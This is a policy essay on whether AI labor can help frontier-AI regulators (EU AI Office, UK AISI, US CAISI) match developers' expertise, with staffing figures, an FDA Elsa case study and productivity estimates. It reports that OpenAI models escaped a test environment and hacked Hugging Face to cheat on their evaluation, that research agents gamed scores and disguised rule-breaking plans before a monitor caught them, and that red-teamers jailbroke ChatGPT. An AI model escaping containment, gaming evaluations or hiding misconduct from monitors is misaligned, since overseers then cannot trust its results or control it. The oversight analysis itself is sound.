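# Can AI Labor Close the Expertise Gap Between Regulators and Frontier AI Developers?

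## The regulators of frontier AI and what they lack

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to examine these models for serious dangers, including help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over the model. These bodies are small, and the companies have more specialists, money and computing power than they do. The companies also know far more about their own models than any outsider does.

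The expertise gap is how far an agency's technical analysis falls short of that of the developers it oversees. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief from the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel argues that the knowledge regulators of frontier AI need is held almost entirely by the firms they regulate. An agency that cannot test a firm's claims itself has to base its decisions on whatever evidence the firm chooses to supply. Von Knebel treats this dependence as a form of regulatory capture.

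AI labor is analytic or clerical work that AI systems do in place of people. If a few dozen officials could direct a great deal of it, their small number might matter less. How much less depends on what the agencies lack and how good their analysis has to be.

### Who can compel, and who can only ask

The European Union has the strongest powers. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024, and the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office in Brussels. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, run evaluations and request access to models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also interview company staff during investigations, according to AP. If officials have a serious and well-founded suspicion of systemic risk, the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall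 a model. *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article from tportal that draws on Politico, describes these measures and reports a penalty of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover for defying them. A3, one of the Office's six units, handles the work on the most advanced models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no such powers. Its staff test leading models, often before release, and tell the companies what they find. A Bloomberg column in Mint pointed out in September 2026 that the companies take part voluntarily and AISI cannot police them. Britain leaves regulation to at least 13 existing regulators whose remits touch AI. Three of them, the communications regulator Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2026. None of the three can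 refuse or pre-approve a new AI product, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). They told the committee that the law on discrimination was largely adequate but that they were short of capacity. The Equality and Human Rights Commission has had the same £17.1 million budget since 2012, which its chair said amounted to a 35 percent cut.

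In the United States, the testing body is a center within the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. Its 2025 mandate, listed in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in the summer of 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the center, though the White House has since drawn its staff closer. The federal government can still block a model. The Commerce Department did so in 2026 when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos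 and Fable models, but that power sat in a different office from CAISI, which had the technical knowledge and only a marginal role in the decision.

US states have some authority of their own. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not provide for state testing of models or give the state power to keep a model off the market.

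### Staff, budgets and pay

Published headcounts for the AI Office range from about 35 to about 145, mainly because some cover one unit and others the whole office. In May 2024 the Commission announced that its new office would employ more than 140 people (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140*, 2024). Reaching that size took well over a year, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* still gave "more than 125" in autumn 2025. A few months before the new powers began, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In August a Commission official put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's Swedish article *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

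For A3, the unit that watches frontier models, Stan gave a staff of 36 on 28 July 2026, Politico gave 37 (as relayed by tportal), and AP gave 38 on 31 July. AP called its 38 "additional", which suggests new recruits, but the number is so close to the other counts that it more likely describes A3 itself as it took on its enforcement role. The researcher Théophile Touzet estimated about 35, and the New York Times gave about 40 in late September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). No source explains why Virkkunen's figure, the earliest of these, is also the highest, though departures or a different way of counting would account for it.

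Almost everyone outside the Commission who has offered a number thinks the unit should be several times larger. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech notice, reported in September that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had signed an open letter asking the Commission to raise the team from 36 to 160 by 2030. Dagens PS says more than 150 people are probably needed. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 for at least 200 across the compliance and safety units together. The AI Office wants another 53 people, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*, but only some of them would strengthen A3, because their work includes centralizing enforcement and running a regulatory sandbox (a scheme in which firms try out products under supervision). The Commission had also promised 80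 extra staff for the AI Act in December 2023, but European Business Review later complained that the count seemed to be spread over the whole office, including its work on international coordination.

AISI said in August 2025 that it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical. A September 2026 column in Mint put the technical staff at more than 100. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* gives "roughly 100 employees", which probably refers to the technical staff alone. It also gives a figure of £360 million, which is total government backing; the annual budget is about £66 million. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the autumn budget of 2026 added £120 million, though the announcement did not specify over how many years. The same budget set aside £40 million for a separate National Agentic Security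 Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The published comparisons of American and British funding can mostly be reconciled. Transformer wrote that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. AISI's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate the New York Times used. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, which makes AISI's budget a little under nine times as large, close to AP's fraction. Transformer counted $15 million for CAISI by adding $5 million, one year's share of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the ratio to a little under six. Transformer also wrote that AISI has more than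 three times CAISI's staff. CAISI would then have fewer than about 80 people if the comparison was with AISI's full staff of 250, or fewer than about 35 if it was with the technical staff.

Congress has discussed two levels of increased funding for CAISI. H.R. 9363, which would give the center a basis in law, provides $20 million a year, and the House science committee advanced it unanimously in June 2026. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million, and a broader draft bill of his has a similar figure. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* says that he offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet say what CAISI would need. Transformer instead attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that limits such bills to the appropriators' ceiling, which was then $20 million. An appropriation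 of $20 million would double the center's funding, and $100 million would put it slightly above AISI's ordinary annual budget.

Developers do not publish what they spend on analyzing the safety of their models, so comparable figures are hard to find. The AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts Anthropic's operating expenses for 2025 at more than $12 billion but gives no source, so the figure deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, one developer spent about 1,200 times CAISI's appropriation and well over 100 times AISI's annual budget. Most of that money had nothing to do with questions a regulator would ask, but it paid for people and machines that the company can use to study those questions when it wants to.

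| | Hold over developers | Staff | Money | Technical pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can compel, fine, restrict and recall | About 145, of whom 35 to 40 or so on frontier models | €46.5 million at the start | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
| UK AISI | Tests by agreement | About 250 (August 2025), with over 100 technical staff in 2026 | About £66 million a year, before the new £120 million | Above normal civil service rates, below industry |
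| US CAISSI | Tests by agreement | Less than a third of AISI's | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Below industry |
| Frontier developers | | | Over $12 billion in operating expenses (Anthropic, 2025) | Often over $1 million |

The pay figures for the AI Office and for industry come from Transformer, which also reports that some packages at AI companies reach hundreds of millions of dollars. A specialist at the top of the AI Office's advertised pay range would earn perhaps an eighth of an ordinary seven-figure industry package.

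### What the gap consists of

The expertise gap includes more than a shortage of staff, though that is its most visible part. An agency can be short of at least seven things: working hours, skill, high-quality models, computing power, access, judgment and legal authority. These shortages call for different remedies, and AI labor can help with some much more than others.

The most obvious shortage is working hours. The AI Office has well over 100 responsibilities, and A3 has to follow every leading American and Chinese developer with a few dozen people. AI Founders therefore expects enforcement to be selective and to start mostly from complaints. Skill is a separate problem, because more hours from people who do not understand how models are trained would not help much. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, told Transformer that rule-writers need detailed knowledge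 of training and deployment to choose a sensible threshold for computing power or decide what a company must make auditable.

When an agency relies on AI labor, the quality of the work is limited by the model that does it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it kept the model from the public because of its hacking ability, and AISI was the only government organization outside the United States to receive it for testing, according to The New York Times. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency as well. Until a developer offers access, a regulator works with weaker models than the developer's own staff, and the length of that delay is the model lag. Regulators are also limited by computing power. AISI's red team, which plays the attacker, sends a model thousands of automated prompts to find one that gets past its safeguards. The number it can try depends on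 how much computing it can pay for, and a developer can pay for vastly more, a difference known here as the compute asymmetry.

Access is the ability to examine and test a developer's models and their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), to see its data, logs and internal results, and to talk to its staff. The AI Office can now formally request some of this, whereas AISI and CAISI depend on developers' consent.

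Regulators also need judgment, which is harder to count, to decide which dangers come first, how much risk is acceptable and whom to believe when experts disagree. Brussels already has a dispute over priorities. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned the European Commission against devoting all its enforcement effort to cybersecurity and loss of control merely because those risks make headlines. More analysis could help the Commission choose its priorities, but officials would still have to make the choice and answer for it.

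Even a strong agency can lack the legal authority to act. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. The EU's enforcers were about to receive their new powers, but Uuk reports that it was unclear whether the AI Act covered the case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The same exemption would have applied even if the enforcement unit had 160 people.

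AI labor directly adds working hours and may add some skill. Its value depends on model quality and computing power, and the agencies are behind on both. It does not give CAISI the right to see a company's logs, and it does not remove exemptions from the AI Act.

### Parity and sufficiency

Closing the gap can mean parity, in which the agency's analysis is as good as the developer's own. It can also mean sufficiency, a weaker standard in which the agency can check the developer's important claims and catch serious errors.

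AISI has come close to having enough expertise to check at least one kind of claim. A developer that releases a chatbot implies to the public that it will not coach criminals. AISI's red team tested OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and got it to provide hacking tips in about six hours. The team shared its results with OpenAI so the company could fix the weakness. The testers did not need to know how to build such a model or to match OpenAI's staff in number, because one clear counterexample was enough to show that the safeguards could fail.

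Parity with the developers would require far more. In the July break-out, as Stan describes it, the models exploited an unknown flaw in third-party software, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems to cheat on their own evaluation. An agency at parity could explain this behavior as well as OpenAI's engineers could, and could say whether the next round of training was likely to make it more common. To do this, it would need the full logs, the training history, the means to retrain and rerun the models under changed conditions, and AI tools as good as the company's for reading the results.

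Whether AI labor can close the gap therefore depends on the standard. Under parity, the developers' own use of AI counts against the agency. A tool that doubles A3's output may also double OpenAI's, and OpenAI will probably have it first. Under sufficiency, the agency has to keep up with the claims worth checking, and their number need not grow in proportion to a company's workforce. An agency could move further from parity while getting better at catching serious errors.

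Outsiders can rarely tell whether an agency has what it needs to do its job. If it reports no errors, the developer may have been careful or the agency may have missed something. Transformer noticed that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which describe the companies' safety tests, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI. This is some evidence in AISI's favor but weaker evidence against CAISI, whose findings may have reached the companies without appearing in the cards. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* also reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its own assessments in June on White House orders.

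### Remedies without AI

The obvious remedy is to hire experts, and Britain has shown that a government can do this. Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* reports that less than three months after its founding, Britain's AISI had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier developers. Its founders kept it free of much civil service procedure, its salaries can exceed the usual pay scales, and it accepts nearly all nationalities for many technical posts. But many of its staff took a pay cut to join, so it relies on people who care more about the work than the salary, and there may not be many more of them.

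The AI Office recruits only EU citizens, on rigid pay scales, through a process that takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct background in AI safety. The office also struggles to retain staff, and it competes for them with other government bodies as well as the private sector. At least two of its members moved to AISI in 2025. Jimmy Farrell of the policy organization Pour Demain told Politico that higher pay would have to come with secure contracts and direct lines of communication. This seems right, since Brussels salaries are good by the standards of almost any other field.

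Secondments bring in specialists for a limited period. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, refers to such periods at CAISI as "tours of duty." Von Knebel reviews the evidence on such exchanges and finds it mixed. Some studies suggest that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give a seconded expert a reason to do the job well. Other evidence shows that commissioners who later join industry favor it more in their last year in office. Rules that forbid a quick return to industry reduce this danger, but they also deter the specialists the agency wants. When a tour ends, the agency loses the expert's knowledge unless it has found a way to keep it.

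Agencies can also pay or consult people who stay outside government. The AI Act has a scientific panel of independent experts, and AISI runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the project had over £27 million for some 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Such grants reach researchers who would never join a government, but they are slower to help with a particular model due for release next month. Also, £5.6 million of the money came from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests.

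Regulators also depend on developers for AI labor. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in model credits and access for the UK's new biosecurity initiative. In the same budget, the government gave AISI £120 million in new funding.

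## The argument that AI can do the work of missing staff

If regulators cannot hire enough specialists, they might use AI to do some of the specialists' work. Applied to frontier developers, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agencies are short mainly of skilled working hours.
2. AI systems can now do much of the work that would fill those hours.
3. An agency can buy AI labor at short notice, without matching industry salaries.
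4. Checking a developer's claim costs much less than producing it.
5. Therefore a small agency can check a large developer.

The argument concludes only that AI labor can give an agency enough expertise to regulate, because an agency can test a claim without being able to repeat the research behind it. Two essays on AI in government support parts of this argument, but neither goes as far as its conclusion.

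### What the advocates claim

In *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage gives three reasons to expect some help from AI, though he does not know how much. First, companies already use it for safety and security work, such as finding flaws in another model's reasoning and watching for misuse. OpenAI's security staff, for example, used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarize material from accounts that ran disinformation campaigns. Second, running a model costs much less than training one, so many copies of older models could look for faults in a new one. Third, AI could help officials make better decisions. An advisor system could give them another opinion, with extra computing power for the most important choices, and could make groupthink less likely. A simulator could show how people might react in an unfamiliar situation. A mediator could take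 confidential information from two sides and suggest a compromise, if both had tested it thoroughly enough to trust it.

Brundage calls these decision aids "quite speculative" for now, because nobody is treating them as an urgent investment. He does not discuss agency size, so the idea that an advisor system could stand in for a specialist whom an agency failed to hire is an inference from his essay. It is a fairly large inference, since an official needs some expertise to recognize bad advice.

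Lizka Vaintrob argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) that the US government must adopt AI if democratic oversight is to remain relevant. Otherwise, companies that use AI well could gain money and political influence while regulators might lose track of what those companies are doing. When she wrote, private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 percent of federal AI contracts. She expects the gap between government and industry to grow, because if AI improves at an accelerating rate, an agency that stays one year behind will fall further behind in what it can do. Waiting also makes agencies more likely to rush to adopt AI during a crisis, with less time to test it.

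Adoption has sped up since then, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), but a few large agencies still account for most of it.

Vaintrob also warns that relying on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies. The companies supply the tools, and an agency without experienced staff cannot easily judge what it is buying. She wants agencies to hire more technical people as well as adopt more AI. Her essay gives good reasons to think that agencies will fall behind without AI, but it does not follow that adopting AI will be enough for them to keep up.

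A bolder version of the argument would give developers much of the work. A government could set very high standards of honesty and integrity for a company's leadership and let the company build more powerful models only if its leaders met them. The company would then have a reason to develop AI tools that monitor its own conduct, and regulators and auditors could adopt the same tools. This would use the work of engineers the government cannot afford to hire. But the company would be helping to design the tools outsiders use to judge it, so independent auditors would have to try hard to break them. A tool that worked less well than expected could also leave officials less watchful than they were without it.

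### Objections to the premises

The shortage of staff at agencies may not be their main problem. Transformer reports that CAISI, though small, has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before the government's export controls took it offline. Its evaluation seems to have had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Transformer doubts that even a budget as large as AISI's would give CAISI the authority it needs. Lack of staff is more clearly the problem at the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers but too few people to use them.

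There is more disagreement about how much of the missing work AI can do. Vaintrob thinks a significant fraction of government work is of a kind that companies have already automated or sped up. At a 2026 conference covered in Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026), Steven Musser, an associate commissioner at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), warned that an AI tool's answers can change from one query to the next. The tool may also report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering the quality of the studies. A regulator of frontier AI would have the same problem with a developer's safety report that contained many weak experiments and one strong one. Musser was talking about current tools, and better models may weigh evidence better.

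The FDA's experience supports the claim that agencies can get AI quickly. It launched its assistant, Elsa, on 2 June 2025, four weeks ahead of schedule and, by its own account, under budget. Hiring has been much slower. But the FDA is a large agency with an office for digital technology, and a unit of 36 people may find AI harder to acquire. Vaintrob lists scarce technical talent, disorganized data and slow procurement among the reasons governments adopt AI late. An agency that avoids paying industry salaries to most of its analysts may still need a few highly paid people to choose the system and keep it working.

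Some claims are easier to check than others. AISI's red team needed only one counterexample to show that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail. To confirm that the safeguards would hold, the team would have to search for a failure and find none, and it could never be sure it had searched enough.

When AI does the checking, someone also has to check the AI's work. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to do a task alone and four hours to verify an AI system's version, and has to do the whole task alone whenever that version is unusable. The system saves time on average only if fewer than six in ten of its attempts are unusable. If verification takes eight hours, the limit falls to two in ten. The fourth premise therefore requires that the agency's checks on its own tools, as well as its checks on developers, take little staff time.

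Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would fail if the developers used AI to produce claims faster than the agency could check them.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA, which reviews new drugs and medical devices, lost a large part of its staff in 2025, the year it introduced Elsa. BioSpace's *Calls for Leadership Stability and Rare Disease Follow-Through at FDA in 2026* (2025) put the loss at some 3,500 employees, or about 20 percent of the workforce, by early July. Gingery's *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025* (2026) reported that the agency gave a similar percentage for its reviewers. The FDA is therefore a good place to look for signs that AI can do the work of missing staff.

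Elsa is a large language model that reads, drafts and summarizes documents. The first version could summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels, help review plans for clinical trials and suggest which sites to inspect. Two days after the launch, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some users found it accurate and helpful while others said it could give wrong answers. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes later complaints that Elsa invented studies and misrepresented real ones.

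Early versions of Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, could use only the documents that staff gave them. In May 2026 the agency released Elsa 4.0 and began to connect it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Reviewers can now search many sets of records with one question. Athni points out that an error in retrieving or combining records can now spread further through a review.

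Most of the evidence on savings comes from the agency. At a conference covered by Skadden, officials said that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for reviews, and that AI was cutting this sharply. Each reviewer could do a third more if Elsa halved that work, and twice as much if it eliminated it. The EU's frontier unit, A3, may divide its time differently, but the same doubling would at best make its 36 people equivalent to 72, fewer than half of the 160 that the open letter to the Commission asked for. Larger gains would require AI to do part of the analysis, where Musser's doubts about evidence apply.

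The most precise figures concern requests for documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Tiffany Branch, a senior FDA manager, said that AI lets the agency process these requests 85 percent more efficiently than it did by hand, according to RAPS's *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*. The FDA receives 12,000 requests a year, and the number is growing by 20 percent annually. Branch's quoted remarks could mean that staff now complete 85 percent more requests per hour, in which case growth at that rate will use up the gain in a little over three years. They could also mean that each request takes 85 percent less time, in which case the gain will last about ten years.

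Officials also reported that AI is 98 percent accurate when it blacks out confidential commercial information. Skadden's account leaves out how they measured this. The figure combines two kinds of error, withholding something the public has a right to see and releasing a company's trade secret.

The FDA expects Elsa 4.0 and HALO to save money but did not say how much, according to MeriTalk's *FDA Rolls Out Latest Version of Elsa AI and a Data Platform*.

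BioSpace's *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (2026) counted 85 decisions in the first half of 2025 and 79 in the first half of 2026. Decisions fell by about 7 percent after the agency had lost about a fifth of its staff, while approvals of novel treatments rose from 19 to 26. Elsa may have helped, but these numbers are poor evidence that it did. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that decisions reflect work done many months before. He also thought that staff had hurried to finish applications in early 2025 because they feared for their jobs, which would have raised that period's count. He and an analyst at Jefferies, an investment bank, blamed much of the later slowdown on leadership changes. The count also does not show whether decisions were correct or on time, and another analyst told BioSpace that the agency had delayed reviews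 and missed deadlines in 2025.

The FDA's hiring plans suggest that its managers do not see Elsa as a replacement for people. In June 2026 the agency was looking for about 2,200 new staff and had secured 600 of them. It still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*).

Staff losses also make AI harder to use safely. The FDA (2026) says that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and outputs in Elsa. This is reassuring if true, but checking everything requires enough experts and limits how much time Elsa can save. Athni warns that sudden cuts could leave too few experts to check Elsa's work, and that errors could make reviews longer. Reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may also gradually lose the skill to notice mistakes. An agency might not discover this for years, because its output would look normal until a serious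 error got through.

An agency that relies on AI labor may need fewer analysts, but it becomes more vulnerable to losing the few people who manage the system. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported that the number of AI uses the FDA disclosed grew 148 percent from 2024 to 2025. By July 2026, however, the chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and the commissioner who had championed Elsa had all left. Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulatory strategy, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led the work across the agency.

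### Tools that choose what to investigate

Other regulators use AI to find cases that deserve attention. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has built a Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool, which scans data on public tenders for signs that companies have secretly agreed who will win a contract, according to the National Law Review (2026). The CMA also plans to develop AI agents that detect harm to consumers on a large scale, and Britain's financial regulator has similar ambitions. The CMA says its technology "complements, rather than replaces, established legal and economic analysis." The National Law Review gives no figures for cartels found, false alarms or hours saved, so its article doesn't show how well the tool works.

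The OECD's *AI in regulatory design and delivery* describes regulators as generally at an early stage with AI, and most of its examples lack measured results. Denmark's product safety authority built a tool that searches the internet for dangerous goods in 16 European countries, which staff previously did by hand. In the Italian province of Trento, the agency that pays farm subsidies used machine learning to revise its criteria for choosing which claims to inspect. The OECD, which worked on the project, calls the new criteria "significantly more effective" but gives no figure. Germany's statistical office is developing a system to estimate the cost of complying with new laws. AI will produce the estimate when the cost is likely to be low, and people will produce it when the cost is likely to be high.

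The FDA uses AI in a similar way to identify low-risk sites for one-day inspections. It began the pilot in April 2026 and soon completed more than 40 of these inspections, according to Sidley's *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* (2026). Inspectors can extend a visit if they see something worrying. But if they see nothing wrong at a dangerous site that the system mistakenly rated low-risk, the site gets only the shorter inspection, and the agency may never learn of the mistake.

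Tools like these are most useful to an agency that has thousands of tenders, products or farms to watch and can look closely at only a few. A3 already knows which developers to examine but has difficulty examining each one in depth. The CMA's tool also works on tender data that public bodies produce, whereas developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. The OECD nevertheless thinks AI may be especially necessary for regulators of AI, because it could let them reassess their rules more often as the technology changes.

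### What the British and American testing centers show

AISI and CAISI can be compared more directly, because both test frontier models by agreement and AISI has several times CAISI's money and staff. In the 2026 system cards that Transformer compared, OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding multiple vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none.

This is roughly what one would expect if analytic capacity matters, since a larger team can try more attacks on a model in the weeks before its release and has more time to follow up the promising ones. It is also harder to explain the difference by legal authority alone, because the two bodies have similar powers.

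But several other things could explain it. CAISI had a politically difficult year, and developers may have become reluctant to discuss its findings in public. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website on the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The order to stop publishing assessments followed in June.

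CAISI also evaluates foreign models and is supposed to coordinate federal agencies on AI risks, which leaves less time for American models. AISI has close ties to the rest of the British government, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, so developers may have more reason to acknowledge its work. The two bodies have agreed to share research and testing, and some joint work could have appeared under AISI's name.

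The sample is also small. It consists of documents from two companies, which decide what to include and whom to credit. A count of vulnerabilities does not show how serious they were or whether the developer had already found them.

Even if capacity does explain the difference, AISI's capacity comes from people and money as well as machines. Its red team automates much of its prompting, so AI labor may account for some of its advantage, but the system cards do not separate this from the work of its technical staff. The bill before Congress would not settle the question either, because it would both modestly increase CAISI's funding and give the center a basis in law. If developers then credited CAISI with more findings, either change could be the cause. Figures for the staff hours and computing power each body spent on a model, along with what it found, would be more informative.

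## Which oversight tasks AI can take over and which wait on human judgment

AI can speed up some of the work of overseeing a frontier model far more than the rest. It helps most with labor-bound tasks, which mainly require hours of skilled work and produce results that someone can check with little effort. Judgment-bound tasks require a person to decide what counts, what is acceptable or whom to believe. AI can help that person prepare, but the task can't be finished until they decide.

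### Eight tasks for one model

An agency can sort its tasks by asking whether the result is easy to check, whether there is a known right answer, how much harm an error would do, and whether the law requires a person to decide. The table gives rough answers for eight tasks that a single new model might create for the agency.

| Task | Cheap to check? | Known right answer? | Cost of an error | Must a person decide by law? | Mostly bound by |
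|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting incident reports | Yes, by sampling | Usually | High if a serious report goes unread | Rarely | Labor |
| Comparing a developer's documents with its legal duties | Yes, if each finding cites a passage | Often | Moderate | Only once the agency alleges a breach | Labor |
| Rerunning a published evaluation | Yes | Yes, the published score | Moderate | No | Labor |
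| Searching for ways past safeguards | Yes, if the search finds one | Not if it finds nothing | High | No | Labor |
| Designing a new test | No | No | High, because later results depend on it | No | Judgment |
| Weighing a safety argument | No | No | High | Usually, if a decision rests on it | Judgment |
| Setting acceptable risk | No | No | Very high | Yes | Judgment |
| Defending a decision in court | No | No | The agency may lose the case | Yes | Judgment |

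The legal answers are the least precise because rules differ between countries. A single task can also include both labor-bound work and work that needs judgment. Sorting a hundred reports of a familiar kind of misuse is labor-bound, but noticing that three odd reports point to a new danger takes judgment. If an agency reruns an evaluation and gets a different score from the developer's, AI can confirm the difference at once, but a person still has to work out whether the developer used a better prompt, tested another version of the model or made a mistake.

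*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, divides developers' share of this work similarly. It lists jobs that future AI systems could largely do alone, including running safety benchmarks and automated attacks on a model's safeguards, and filing transparency reports. But some testing depends on people to write prompts by hand and look for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet.

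### How much faster a team can get

AI that works 20 times as fast as a person does not make an agency 20 times as productive, because people still have to do the rest of the work. If AI takes over a share p of the hours and makes that share k times as fast, the team's output rises by a factor of

G = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / k)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. Suppose a review of one model takes 100 hours and p is 0.6, so 40 hours of the work still need people. If k is 20, the other 60 hours shrink to 3, so the review takes 43 hours and the team can complete about 2.3 times as many. Even if AI did its share instantly, the review would still take 40 hours, so G could never exceed 2.5. If p is 0.9 and k is still 20, the review takes 14.5 hours and G is about 6.9.

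These inputs are illustrative, and k has to account for the time people spend checking the AI's work. If an analyst needs four hours to check the AI's version of a ten-hour task, k is only 2.5, however quickly the AI finished.

| Share of hours AI takes over | G if k = 2.5 | G if k = 20 | G if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90 percent | 2.2 | 6.9 | 10 |

An agency that checks AI work slowly gains less from handing AI 90 percent of its staff hours than an agency that checks quickly gains from handing over 60 percent.

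G would have to reach about 4.4 for the 36 people in A3, the EU's frontier unit, to do the work of the 160 that the open letter asked for. With k at 20, AI would need to take over about 82 percent of the unit's hours, and even instant AI would need to take over more than three-quarters. Whether that is possible depends on how much of the unit's work is judgment-bound.

### Research with a score to improve

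AI does well at research when a score shows whether it has succeeded. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to build automated researchers and assigned them ten well-known kinds of model misbehavior, such as lying under pressure, agreeing with a user's false belief or obeying a disguised harmful request.

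Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator then scored the result on three to five public benchmarks, and the agent could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions. On all ten problems, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

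Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and each researcher received $150 an hour. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic employs two of the study's three authors.

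Agents like these could help a regulator rerun known tests or try many variations on them. But someone had to choose the benchmarks first, and the choice mattered, because when the agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Such agents also can't work on a danger that nobody has learned to measure, and regulators particularly want to find those dangers.

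The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and a few disguised a plan that broke the rules. A monitoring system caught these cases, and none became a reported result. An agency that used similar agents would need its own monitor and could not be sure how many cases the monitor had missed.

### Research without a score

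Designing a new test is closer to open-ended research, which AI has done much worse at. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper, from a team that included AISI researchers, was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents could not look up the findings because neither paper was public.

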